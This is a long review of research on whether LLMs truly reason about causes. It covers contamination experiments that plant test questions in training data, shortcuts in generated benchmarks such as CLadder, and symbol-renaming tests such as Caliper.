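Even a stronger model might not have gained from seeing the sentences in training. The prompt already contains the sentence, so only recalling its label would help, and the abstracts in the Pile don't come with labels. The labels for the newer sentences are also less certain, because a classifier trained on the human labels assigned them. Its mistakes would tend to lower scores on these unseen sentences and make exposure look beneficial, so they probably didn't cause the null result.

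### How many copies it takes

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues trained small models from scratch on web text to which they had added whole questions from seven multiple-choice tests. These tests included PIQA and Social IQa, which, like COPA, test everyday knowledge. They added each question 4, 12, 32 or 144 times, in the exact wording of the later test, and kept 10,000 other questions out of the training data. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

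| Model size (parameters) | Not planted | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Four copies added 6 points for the smallest model and about 16 for the two largest, even though the larger models trained on more text (about 20 tokens per parameter for every model). Bordt and colleagues estimate that a single copy could add up to 3 points.

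Most recent models train on far more text than that, which can remove the effect. When the team gave the smallest model 15 times as much text, 12 copies no longer made a measurable difference. In another run, they inserted the copies early and continued training on fresh text until even 144 copies produced no gain. They also inserted four copies of four tests partway through the training of OLMo-7B. Scores rose by 17 points on average, but 87% of that rise disappeared during the next 13% of the remaining training.

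Forgetting depended on continued training on new text, and it was weakest for questions whose copies were spread evenly through training. COPA has circulated since 2011, so its copies are probably spread evenly too.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained pairs of larger models, with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, on the same web text, and planted test questions up to 256 times in the data of one model in each pair. With 100 billion tokens of text, a single copy was enough to raise accuracy on PIQA and two other tests. With 500 billion tokens, each copy had a weaker effect. The 8-billion-parameter models needed fewer copies than the smaller ones. When the team planted questions only in the first quarter of training, the finished model did not retain them. *Gaperon* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers deliberately added test sets to its data near the end of training,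 but the gain was smaller than they had expected.

Model size and the amount of training text therefore have opposite effects on the gain per copy. Commercial models are larger than these experimental models and are trained on more text, so nobody can infer a commercial model's gain per copy from these tables.

Planted questions also allow a fair test of membership inference, which WikiMIA could not provide, because chance alone determines which questions the model has seen. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this test on the 8-billion-parameter Hubble model in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*. For MMLU, Min-K% Prob had an AUC of 0.55 for questions planted once, 0.77 for 16 copies and 1.00 for 64 or more. The method is therefore nearly useless for detecting single copies, which can already add a few points to a score.

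They propose that developers deliberately plant a few test questions at known rates and use them to correct the score. The corrected mark for each question is

p × c + (1 − p) × y,

where p is the estimated probability that the question leaked, c is the estimated probability that the model would have got it right without a leak, and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer with p = 0.8 and c = 0.6 would count as 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68. The tempting shortcut is to drop the suspicious questions. In their simulations that worked when questions had leaked at random, but not when the hard ones had leaked more often, because an easier test remained.

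### Long solutions are harder to recite

All these tests are multiple choice or need only a very short answer. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied a test that requires a written solution in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (presented at NeurIPS 2025 as *Causally Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Benchmarks*). They trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems with solutions. With 10 copies or fewer, the models solved almost none of the problems. At around 100 copies, scores jumped close to the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

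The scores depended heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. At temperature 0, the program always takes the token that the model rates most probable. At temperature 1, it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. Suppose a model has memorised a solution and gives each correct next token a probability of 99%. At temperature 0, it reproduces the whole solution, however long. At temperature 1, it reproduces 100 tokens without error about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and 400 tokens only about 2% of the time (0.99⁴⁰⁰).

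Real models tend to grow more certain as they proceed. Schaeffer and colleagues describe this by writing the negative log-probability of token number t as

L(t) ≈ E + A × t^(−α).

The sum of L(t) over the whole solution is the negative logarithm of the model's chance of completing it. If E is above zero, that chance shrinks exponentially with length, as in the example. If E is close to zero and α is above 1, L(t) falls so quickly that the chance levels off above zero, and the model can recite solutions of any length.

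Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models and cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. With 316 copies of the test data in its training data, the largest model lost about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it on solutions of 400 tokens.

This does little to protect most causal tests, because their answers are a letter or a yes or no. The multiple-choice results of Bordt and colleagues are the better guide for COPA and e-CARE.

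### Reworded copies

In some experiments, the gain from training on test questions disappears when the wording changes. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the MATH problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, and their contaminated models then solved almost none. Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained models on MMLU questions, rewording each copy differently, and the models scored at chance on the originals. They also added sentences to the training data from WinoGrande, a test made of paired sentences in which a small change reverses the answer. Models trained on one sentence of a pair did worse on the other than on entirely new sentences.

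Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, found that Llama 2 models fine-tuned on leaked tests also gained more on the exact wording they had trained on. They measured how much better each model did on the original questions than on reworded ones, then subtracted the same gap for the model before fine-tuning. The result was 18.7 points for models trained on the original questions and −9.1 for models trained on the reworded ones. The subtraction corrects for differences in difficulty between the two versions. On one test, even clean models did 21 points worse on the reworded version because it was harder.

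By contrast, reworded copies helped as much as exact ones in the MuSR experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues. To measure how common such copies are, the same team searched all of Olmo 3's later training data and 1% of its pre-training data for texts close in meaning to each test question, then had a language model judge the matches. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a programming test, and for 76% of the problems from Codeforces. From these matches they estimated a natural rate of about 4 duplicates of a given question per 10,000 training examples.

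They then added reworded MuSR questions to the training data at that rate. They trained each model on 10,000 examples, including four rewordings of each of 125 questions. The table shows the gain in percentage points over the same model trained without the rewordings.

| Model | Questions with planted rewordings | Other MuSR questions |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | +16.9 | +11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | +13.2 | +9.9 |
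| Qwen3.5 9B | +15.3 | +11.4 |

The term "natural rate" makes the design sound slightly more realistic than it was. The models were trained on the data ten times, which exposed them to rewordings of each planted question 40 times. After five passes, the Olmo 3 version trained with the planted questions showed no gain on the other questions, and part of its later lead over the clean version came from the clean version getting worse.

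Rewording probably mattered much more in some experiments than it did here because the models' prior ability and training text differed. The MATH models could solve almost nothing without a leak, and the 8-billion-parameter Hubble model trained on 100 billion tokens scores only 28% on MMLU, so there was little skill for the planted text to build on. Olmo 3 already answered 66% of MuSR correctly in the earlier experiment. Each question in that experiment also came with step-by-step reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, so Olmo 3 may have learned how to solve such puzzles as well as which answers were right. Learning to solve such puzzles is different from reciting answers, but it still makes the score a poor measure of general reasoning ability.

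Causal tests given to current models look more like the second case, because the models can already do them and their fine-tuning data may well contain worked problems of the same type.

### Planting a causal fact

Feng and colleagues came closest to a planting experiment on causal questions. A count of how often a corpus states a real causal relation misses most of the ways to phrase it, and *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) shows that near-copies also contribute to memorisation, so counting exact copies can mislead. Feng and colleagues therefore invented 100 causal relations between things with names such as "blaonge" and "goloneke", inserted statements of each relation into ordinary documents between 0 and 1,000 times, and fine-tuned OLMo-7B on the result. The model identified what causes what more accurately as the number of statements rose (correlation 0.97).

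The model could not have learned about a blaonge from any other text, so this is clean evidence that repetition teaches causal facts, but it is little evidence of whether the model can reason with them. The Hubble experiments suggest that varied wording may even help with facts. In one question format, the larger model was given only an invented person's name, and it recalled details about that person more often after training on many reworded biographies than after training on exact copies. A causal claim that appears on the web in many different wordings may therefore be easier for a model to use than a test question copied equally often.

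### The missing experiment

None of these studies added causal test questions together with their answers to the training data. An experiment that did so could randomly assign a few thousand new questions, similar to the e-CARE question about Tom and the copper block, to five groups. For a question like the copper one, the training data would contain the exact question and answer, a reworded version with its answer, the general fact that copper conducts heat, an unlabelled story about someone in Tom's position, or nothing, depending on the group. The number of copies would range from one to a few hundred. The model would have to score well above chance on the questions for which nothing was added, which rules out most of the models in the PubMed study.

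Each question would also need a twin in which an intervention changes the answer, such as someone handing Tom a thick oven glove before he picks up the block. If planting the original question in the training data raised the score on the original but lowered it on the twin, as happened with WinoGrande, the model would be repeating a memorized answer. If both scores rose, it would have learned something about how heat affects hands. If planting the bare fact helped as much as planting the question, keeping the questions secret would do little to protect a causal test.

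## Causal questions generated from random causal models

A test designer who invents the facts does not need to know what a model has read, or when. A program randomly draws a causal graph and a set of probabilities, calculates the answer to a question about them, and then puts the question into words. It can generate new questions after a model comes out, using combinations of numbers that have never been published. The model cannot have memorised the answers to these questions, but it could still have learned how the program tends to write them.

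### How CLadder makes a question

The best-known generator of this kind is CLadder, which Jin and colleagues released in 2023. It makes a question in four steps:

1. It picks a causal graph from a small fixed set. In one of these graphs, a common cause affects both the treatment and the outcome, and the treatment also affects the outcome. Every variable has just two values, such as "recovers" and "does not recover".
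2. It picks one of ten query types. Between them, these cover observation, intervention and counterfactuals.
3. It sets the probabilities and computes the exact answer.
4. It names the variables and fills in sentence templates that describe the graph, give the probabilities needed for the calculation, and ask a yes-or-no question.

*CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2025) describes the most widely used set, which has 10,112 questions worded as everyday, counter-intuitive or nonsense stories. The everyday stories come from the literature on causality. The counter-intuitive ones replace one variable with something unrelated, so that ear shape affects tar deposits in the lungs, or the full moon affects vaccination rates. The nonsense ones use made-up words, as in "zory affects gwet". A model that answers from general knowledge should do well on the everyday stories, go wrong on the counter-intuitive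 ones and guess on the nonsense ones.

In one everyday question, talent and effort both affect admission to elite institutions, and their correlation among admitted students is −0.66. The question is whether talent affects effort in this group. The answer is no. Students with less talent needed more effort to get in, so the two are correlated among those admitted even though neither affects the other. Statisticians call this collider bias.

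### One question worked through

Here is an invented question in CLadder's style. Half of patients are severely ill and half are mildly ill. Doctors treat 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. Among severe patients, 50% recover if treated and 40% if untreated. Among mild patients, 90% recover if treated and 80% if untreated. Does treatment raise the chance of recovery?

Doctors treat 50 out of 100 patients, 40 with severe illness and 10 with mild illness. Of these, 20 + 9 = 29 recover, or 58%. The 50 untreated patients include 10 severe and 40 mild cases, of whom 4 + 32 = 36 recover, or 72%. Treated patients recover less often mainly because most of them were severely ill to begin with.

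An intervention would treat everybody regardless of severity, so half of the treated patients would be severe and half mild. The adjustment formula uses these proportions:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) P(z), summed over the values of z.

Here X is treatment, Y is recovery and z is severity. The formula gives

- everyone treated: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70
- nobody treated: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.60.

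The answer is yes because the treatment helps, but a model that ignored the numbers and recalled that medical treatments usually help would give the same answer.

A reversed version prevents this. In it, doctors treat 80% of mild patients and 20% of severe ones, and the recovery rates of treated and untreated patients are swapped. Treated patients now recover more often than untreated ones (0.72 against 0.58), but treatment is harmful: the recovery rate would be 0.60 if everyone were treated and 0.70 if no one were. A model that relies on either recall or the raw comparison therefore gives the wrong answer.

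If the test had only these two versions, a model could answer correctly every time by giving the opposite of what the raw comparison suggests. Adding two more versions, in which doctors treat half of each group, prevents this.

| Version | Recovery, treated / untreated patients | Recovery, everyone / nobody treated | Correct answer | Answer from recall | Answer from raw comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
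| Helps; severe patients treated more | 0.58 / 0.72 | 0.70 / 0.60 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harms; mild patients treated more | 0.72 / 0.58 | 0.60 / 0.70 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Helps; half of each group treated | 0.70 / 0.60 | 0.70 / 0.60 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harms; half of each group treated | 0.60 / 0.70 | 0.60 / 0.70 | No | Yes | No |

Answering from memory, following the raw comparison and reversing the raw comparison are now each right half the time, no better than guessing. A model can still answer all four versions correctly by comparing treated with untreated patients in the mild group alone. This shortcut fails only if the treatment helps one group and harms the other. If treatment lowered recovery among severe patients from 0.4 to 0.2 in the original question, overall recovery with treatment would be 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.55, below the 0.60 without it. The answer would then depend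 on the proportion of severe cases.

CLadder has this weakness. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, found that nearly all of its questions about average treatment effects can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities in the text and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease", even though some of those questions contain seven probabilities.

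### Scores have risen since 2023

When CLadder came out, GPT-4 answered 70.4% of its questions correctly with step-by-step prompting, and 62% of the counterfactual ones. Guessing would give about 50%. Models trained to reason at length before answering have since scored higher. Vamosi and Forkert tested a version of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, both open models with 32 billion parameters, on the full set, where they scored 78.0% and 84.2%. When the two models debated the questions they disagreed on, their scores rose to 87.5% and 89.4%.

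Clarke and colleagues used CLadder's program to generate 9,866 new questions. The table shows the percentage that OpenAI's models answered correctly, with and without extended reasoning.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.5 | – |
| GPT-4 | 71.0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.6 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3 | 91.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4 | 93.5 |

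In their review of causal tests, Yang and colleagues objected that CLadder's stories might still let a model use what it already knows about which of two things causes the other. They also doubted that a model would follow the instruction to imagine a self-contained hypothetical world. Neither problem seems to matter much for GPT-5.5 with reasoning, which scored 95.2% on CLadder's published counter-intuitive questions and 94.1% on the nonsense ones, about the same as on the everyday ones.

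Recalled facts seem to affect models that answer immediately. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) found that replacing variable names with symbols lowered these models' scores most on familiar topics like vaccines and smoking.

### Learning the generator

Fresh numbers don't help if the answer can be predicted without them. Clarke and colleagues read CLadder's code and found several such cases. In collider-bias questions, the program calculates and prints a correlation but never uses it to determine the answer. The answer is always no when the question asks whether one variable affects the other, and always yes when it asks whether one does not affect the other. In many other questions, the story is enough to predict the answer, because each story's effects tend to run in a fixed direction.

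To test how well such patterns predict the answers, they trained a random forest, a simple statistical method that combines many decision trees. They gave it only surface features of each question, such as its length, the first, second and last probabilities, which of them was larger, and whether phrases like "more likely" occurred. It answered 87% of questions correctly, more than any language model in the table did without reasoning.

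Language models can learn the patterns too. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned four open models that had probably not seen CLadder. Before fine-tuning, the models scored between 52% and 64% on the fresh questions. All four scored above 80% after training on 2,000 published CLadder questions with answers, and above 94% after 16,000. The training and test questions did not overlap, so the exact-match searches used on older tests would not detect this kind of contamination.

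CLadder has been public since 2023, and many online repositories contain copies. Clarke and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's o4-mini produced CLadder-style output without being asked. They conclude that the most likely explanation for current models' high scores is that the models learned superficial patterns from CLadder's data.

Their own results by query type make it doubtful that this is the full explanation. The table compares the random forest with three models that used reasoning.

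| Query type | Random forest | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect | 96.8 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Effect on those who got the treatment | 99.0 | 88.6 | 88.6 | 88.3 |
| Collider bias | 100.0 | 58.6 | 94.5 | 69.7 |
| Counterfactual with fixed rules | 48.6 | 88.9 | 94.0 | 93.4 |

Collider bias questions have the simplest pattern, so a model that had learned CLadder's patterns should get them all right. But GPT-5.2 did little better than guessing, and GPT-5.6 Sol got three in ten wrong. On counterfactuals with fixed rules, where the random forest found no usable pattern, all three models scored around 90%. Reasoning raised GPT-5.5's score on these counterfactuals from 70% to 94%, which would be surprising if the model were only recognising a template. The models may have learned subtler patterns than the forest did, and exposure to CLadder may well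 have raised their scores somewhat, but much of their performance probably comes from something closer to working out the answers.

Clarke and colleagues also removed the background and the description of the graph from the questions. This lowered the overall accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, although the answer formally depends on the graph. The result is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because the remaining text can hint at what was removed. If the treatment question above lost its first sentences but kept the recovery rates for mild and severe patients, most readers would still guess that severity matters and how to use it. CLadder also accepts only yes or no, so a model that noticed the missing information would still have had to guess.

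With some or all of the probabilities removed, accuracy stayed 11 to 21 points above the expected 50%. Patterns learned from CLadder could explain this, but so could ordinary knowledge, since the questions used everyday stories and a model can often guess the direction of an effect. Collider-bias questions can also be answered without their correlation. So a score well above 50% on CLadder does not by itself show that a model did the calculation.

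Small changes in wording can sharply lower accuracy. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 attempts, but got it wrong almost every time when "hard" was removed from "hard-working". On a nearly identical question with different variable names, it was right in only 8% of attempts. These runs appear to have been done without extended reasoning, so they are weak evidence about the scores above 90%.

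### Whether the skill carries over

If the models can do causal calculations, they should also do well on a similar test with different templates. Clarke and colleagues tried CounterBench, a set of 1,200 counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. Every language model they had not fine-tuned scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where guessing gives 50%. The random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1%, so the two tests evidently share some surface patterns.

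*Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores on the same test. OLMo 3.1 32B scored 68.3%, compared with 50.4% in the study by Clarke and colleagues, and Qwen3-4B, a model far smaller than GPT-5.5, scored 67.6%. Clarke and colleagues asked the commercial models for a one-word answer, and differences in prompting or in how the teams read the answers could account for the gap. Until someone explains it, the near-chance scores are weak evidence that the models' skill does not extend beyond CLadder.

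Dai and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on CDCR, a training set built from CLadder questions, and its CLadder score rose from 71.2% to 82.0%. But its average over seven causal tests, including CLadder, fell from 58.4% to 53.6%, and its score on CaLM, a test similar to CLadder, fell from 59.3% to 46.3%. When they trained the model on questions from their own generator, UniCo, its CLadder score rose to 79.0% and its average to 68.1%. A higher CLadder score can therefore come from narrow training that makes a model worse on other causal tests, or from broader training that improves its results on them too.

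The same applies to other public generators. Chen and colleagues built their training problems the same way as those in CaLM, the test on which their model improved most.

### Drawing the graph at random too

UniCo generates its causal graphs at random, whereas CLadder draws them from a short list, which makes its templates easier to learn. UniCo adds one variable at a time, up to ten, and gives each new variable one or two causes from those already present. It then shuffles the variables' labels, so that their numbering doesn't reveal which came first, and draws a probability for every combination of causes. Standard software computes the exact answer. UniCo can present the question in symbols, as a short computer program, or as a story that a language model writes around a news item or other passage.

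Random graphs produce many easy questions. To check whether a question about an average effect needs adjustment, Dai and colleagues delete every arrow that leaves the treatment. If no open path then connects treatment and outcome, seeing the treatment and imposing it give the same result, so a model can answer by subtracting one observed rate from another. In the question about severe and mild patients, the path through severity remains, so adjustment is necessary. Without filtering, 73.5% of UniCo's average-effect questions needed no adjustment. Qwen3-8B correctly answered 48.6% of the questions that needed no adjustment, but only 17.8% of those that needed it.

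Dai and colleagues discard many of the easy questions, which reduces their share of average-effect questions to 39.2%. Most of UniCo's questions require a number instead of yes or no, so guessing adds almost nothing to a model's score. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 46.1% on a sample of 100 questions of each type. This result shows that a score above 90% on CLadder should not be taken as typical of generated causal tests, although GPT-5.4-mini is small by current standards and its score doesn't measure what the best models can do.

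A manual check of 50 CLadder questions found 8 with missing information, ambiguous wording or a wrong answer, while a check of 50 UniCo questions found none. If CLadder as a whole has the same rate of faults as its sample, GPT-5.5 must agree with the answer key on many faulty questions. The intended answer may be obvious despite the faults, or the model may have learned which answers are usually marked correct in CLadder. A sample of 50 questions is too small to conclude much more.

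### Questions that come with data

CLadder states the causal graph and supplies every number the calculation needs. As *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out, it therefore measures formal reasoning in a closed setting. Someone who wants to know whether a drug works usually has a table of patient data and must decide which variables matter, estimate the rates, and judge whether the data can answer the question.

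Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, generated tables of this kind for a test called CausalPitfalls, which has 75 questions and 75 simulated datasets of more than 500 rows each. In one set, as in the reversed version of the treatment question, a drug looks helpful overall but harms both young and old patients. The easiest questions name the variable to adjust for, while the hardest ask only whether the drug affects recovery.

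The best of the ten models, OpenAI's o4-mini, earned 41% of the available marks when it answered directly and 43% when it could write code. Its score for direct answers fell from 61% on the easiest questions to 18% on the hardest. GPT-4o marked the answers, and its marks differed from human graders' by an average of 11% of the maximum. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

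Models can still answer from recalled associations when the data are simulated. Du, Chen and colleagues gave three models the same data about a drink, named "HealthPlus" in one version and "UltraSugar" in the other. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the drink beneficial every time, including when it was harmful.

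*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests newer models. A program draws a causal graph and equations, and a language model then names the variables and writes a story. A further step checks the story against the graph and returns it for any corrections. The program then generates a table of data, sometimes replacing a variable with several noisy measurements of it. The model under test works as an agent, writing and running code on the files without internet access. It may have to reconstruct the graph, estimate an effect, give a range for it, or say that the question cannot be answered from the data.

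In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. The permeability of the subsoil affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody has measured it. The subsidy changes irrigation without affecting erosion directly, but an analyst can use it to work out irrigation's average effect only with further assumptions, for example that irrigation has the same effect on every field. The story doesn't include such assumptions, so the correct answer is that the average effect is not identifiable. The most common reasoning error was claiming that an effect was identifiable when it wasn't, usually in stories of this type.

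Leban and colleagues tested twelve agents three times each on two exams. The "realistic" exam has 100 tasks in proportions based partly on published causal studies, and the hard exam has 200. The overall score combines wrong decisions, numerical errors and mistakes in graphs or lists of variables, so lower is better and zero is perfect. The pass rate is the percentage of correct answers on tasks with a definite right answer, including those where the agent should decline. The table shows six of the twelve agents.

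| Agent | Realistic: score | Realistic: pass rate | Hard: score | Hard: pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21 | 96.1 | 0.73 | 90.4 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.27 | 72.8 | 0.56 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.28 | 73.5 | 0.64 | 83.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.29 | 68.6 | 0.63 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.56 | 81.0 | 1.42 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.66 | 59.2 | 1.59 | 47.4 |

GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate on both exams but ranked fourth on the hard one because the ranges it gave for its estimates were poor. The order of the top models is uncertain because Astra's score on the realistic exam varied from 0.16 to 0.30 between runs. Claude Fable 5.1's pass rate on that exam probably understates its reasoning ability, because its provider's safety system refused some tasks and these counted as failures.

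On the realistic exam, the agents reconstructed the graph from the story perfectly in 606 of 612 attempts. They had more trouble judging what the graph allowed them to conclude. Agents that answered nearly every answerable question correctly still declined only about half of the unanswerable ones. Most of their ranges that missed the true value were centred correctly but too narrow. CLadder tests neither judgement, since all its questions are meant to have an answer and none requires a range. GPT-5.5, which scored 94.7% on CLadder, came eleventh of twelve on both CausalDS exams.

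Recall helps a model little when it has to estimate an effect from an invented table. Some of the variable names come from CauseNet, a collection of causal claims from the web, but results stayed stable when Leban and colleagues changed only the names and the story. The generator is more vulnerable to contamination because they have published its code, along with the realistic exam and its answers. They can generate a new exam at any time, but it will follow the same rules. For example, the basic pattern in the irrigation story always makes the average effect unidentifiable, and a model could learn to give that answer whenever it detects the pattern, without working out why it is correct.

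Clarke and colleagues suggest comparing language models with a simple model trained on the same public data. For CausalDS, a designer could train such a model on the published exam and test it on a new exam. If it got a decision right from the wording alone, the same correct decision by an agent would be poor evidence of causal reasoning.

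## Keeping the causal structure and changing the words

A test designer can also take an existing question and change only its familiar words. If "smoking" becomes X1 and "cancer" becomes X2 while the causal graph and the numbers stay the same, the correct answer does not change. A model that works from the graph and the numbers should do equally well on both versions, while a model that relies on what it has read about smoking should do worse on the symbolic version. Yu and Zhou call the difference in accuracy between the two versions the lexical gap.

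### How Caliper changes a question

The Caliper method uses the list of variables that comes with each CLadder question. A program replaces the variables' names, including plurals, with X1, X2 and so on, in order of appearance. It doesn't change the numbers in the question or words such as "increase" and "probability".

In one item, the probability of a ringing alarm is 42% for people who don't drink coffee and 66% for people who do. The final question changes like this:

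- Original: "Will drinking coffee increase the chance of ringing alarm?"
- Renamed: "Will X2 coffee increase the chance of ringing X1?"

Qwen2.5-14B correctly answered yes to the original question with almost complete confidence, and no to the renamed version with 55% confidence. But the program had replaced "drinking" and left "drink" and "coffee" unchanged, so the second question is barely intelligible. Yu and Zhou acknowledge that this happens occasionally and argue that it can't explain most of their results.

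Another printed item may have a worse fault. Unless it contains a misprint, renaming the variables changed the problem. Among patients assigned a drug, 59% take it and 29% have freckles. Among the other patients, 18% take it and 30% have freckles. The original question is whether taking the drug increases the chance of freckles. The renamed version replaces "freckles" with X3 and "treatment" with X2, but its question is about X2.

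The freckles question also shows that a model needs the causal graph to reason from structure. Assignment raises drug-taking by 41 percentage points and lowers freckles by 1. If assignment affects freckles only through drug-taking, the effect of taking the drug is −0.01/0.41, or about −0.02, so the answer is no. The graph supplies that assumption. CLadder's questions normally describe the graph, but none of the printed items does. The paper may have left the descriptions out to save space. If the models didn't get them either, familiar words were their main clue to the graph, and even a perfect reasoner could have done worse without those words.

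### The results on CLadder

Yu and Zhou used 1,500 CLadder questions with everyday wording, 500 for each rung of the ladder of causation. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers for five small models, with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters.

| Kind of question | Original | Renamed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 50.8 | 51.2 | −0.4 |
| Intervention | 61.8 | 54.2 | +7.6 |
| Counterfactual | 56.0 | 53.4 | +2.7 |

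They also tested nine larger models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Hermes families, with 70 billion to about a trillion parameters. On the interventional questions, these models averaged 64.2% with the original names and 57.5% with symbols, and eight of the nine did worse with symbols. Yu and Zhou conclude that larger models have the same weakness, and that the models show little evidence of reasoning from causal structure once the familiar words are gone.

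The drop on interventions is larger than it looks, because guessing alone scores 50%. After correction for guessing, the small models' accuracy was about 24% on the original questions and 8% on the renamed ones.

The lack of a gap on observational questions is much weaker evidence. Yu and Zhou take it to mean that symbols don't simply make every question harder. But the small models scored 50.8% on the original observational questions, so their accuracy had almost no room to fall. The same problem affects comparisons between kinds of interventional question. The gap was 10.7 points on average treatment effects, where the models' original accuracy was 72.0%, and 4.8 points on questions about adjusting for other variables, where it was 53.1%.

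Yu and Zhou also applied Caliper to CLadder's nonsense questions. As they expected, the average gap on interventions was close to zero. Qwen2.5-7B answered no to all of these questions, Mistral 7B answered yes to 92% of them, and the other three models scored near chance. These low scores on CLadder's original wording suggest that the small models do need familiar words, but replacing one set of meaningless names with another could hardly lower the scores further.

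The gap on interventions varied widely by topic, from 21.3 points for vaccines to −8.8 for water, where the models did better with symbols. Smoking (12.1) and obesity (16.7) also had large gaps, as expected if the models were recalling well-known facts. But candles and penguins (both 18.5) had large gaps too, and taxes had a gap of −1.7. Yu and Zhou say the topics with the largest gaps have strong real-world associations, but they report no separate measure of familiarity. Some of the spread is probably chance, because the 500 questions cover at least eleven topics, which leaves an average of at most about 45 questions per topic.

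### Replacing every noun

Caliper treats two other tests, e-CARE and CRASS, differently. Neither comes with a list of variables, so Caliper replaces every noun in the question and the options. CRASS has 274 counterfactual questions about everyday situations, with four options each. *Compressed Causal Reasoning* (2025) points out that it has no explicit causal graph. An invented question in the style of CRASS is "A girl dropped a glass on a stone floor. What would have happened if she had dropped it on a pillow?"

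| Test | Small models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| CRASS | 74.8 → 47.8 | 91.6 → 62.0 |
| e-CARE | 68.3 → 57.2 | 81.1 → 63.0 |

The averages for small models leave out Qwen2.5-7B, which chose the same answer every time.

These drops are much larger than those on CLadder, but they are weak evidence of contamination because even a perfect reasoner would do worse on the reworded questions. Under this rule, the e-CARE question about the copper block becomes roughly "X1 holds an X2 X3 in his X4 and heats it over an X5", and the options are that his X6 get burnt or that the X3 stays the same. The answer depends on whether X2 conducts heat, which the reader can't tell without knowing what X2 is. CLadder's questions are supposed to supply everything needed for the answer, but commonsense questions require outside knowledge, such as what copper is.

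Yu and Zhou found that models were more likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one when more of a question's nouns were replaced. On e-CARE, this happened in 21% of cases with two or fewer nouns replaced and in 37% with eight or more. That fits their explanation, but one would expect the same result if each replacement removed information.

The paper's headline statistic combines the three tests. The gap was positive in 39 of 40 model-test pairs, which would happen by chance about four times in 100 billion. But 26 of those pairs involve CRASS or e-CARE. On CLadder's interventional questions alone, 13 of the 14 models did worse with symbols. That is still good evidence that the gap exists, although the models' results aren't independent because they all answered the same questions.

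### Models that had to answer at once

For the small models, Yu and Zhou compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word. They told the larger models to output only the answer. None of the models could write out the arithmetic before answering, which may be why models with hundreds of billions of parameters scored only 64% on the original questions.

The team also tried three other prompts on the small models.

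- **A five-step form** asked the model to list the graph, name the intervention and then compute the answer. The average gap shrank from 7.0 to 3.8 points, but only because accuracy on the original questions fell by more than accuracy on the renamed ones.
- **Five solved examples** reduced the gap to 1.4 points, again mostly by lowering scores on the original questions. Qwen2.5-14B was an exception. It answered 72.2% of the renamed questions correctly, compared with 64.0% of the originals without examples.
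- **A four-step reasoning prompt** from the CLadder paper produced no usable answer in 48% of cases. The limit of 256 tokens probably cut off many of the responses.

The result for Qwen2.5-14B suggests that a model with a large gap can still handle symbols. But the five examples may have taught it only to compare the first two probabilities rather than to reason about causes. Clarke and colleagues found this shortcut in CLadder.

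DeepSeek-R1 was the only reasoning model Yu and Zhou tested. Its gaps were 3.2 points on CLadder, 15.7 on CRASS and 15.1 on e-CARE, all smaller than the averages for the larger models. About a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer. The CLadder gap could easily be due to chance, since the margin of error would be about four points either way if R1 answered 500 questions and renaming changed whether it was right on a fifth of them. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.5 did about as well on CLadder's nonsense questions as on its everyday ones, so the best recent models don't seem to need familiar names for this kind of problem.

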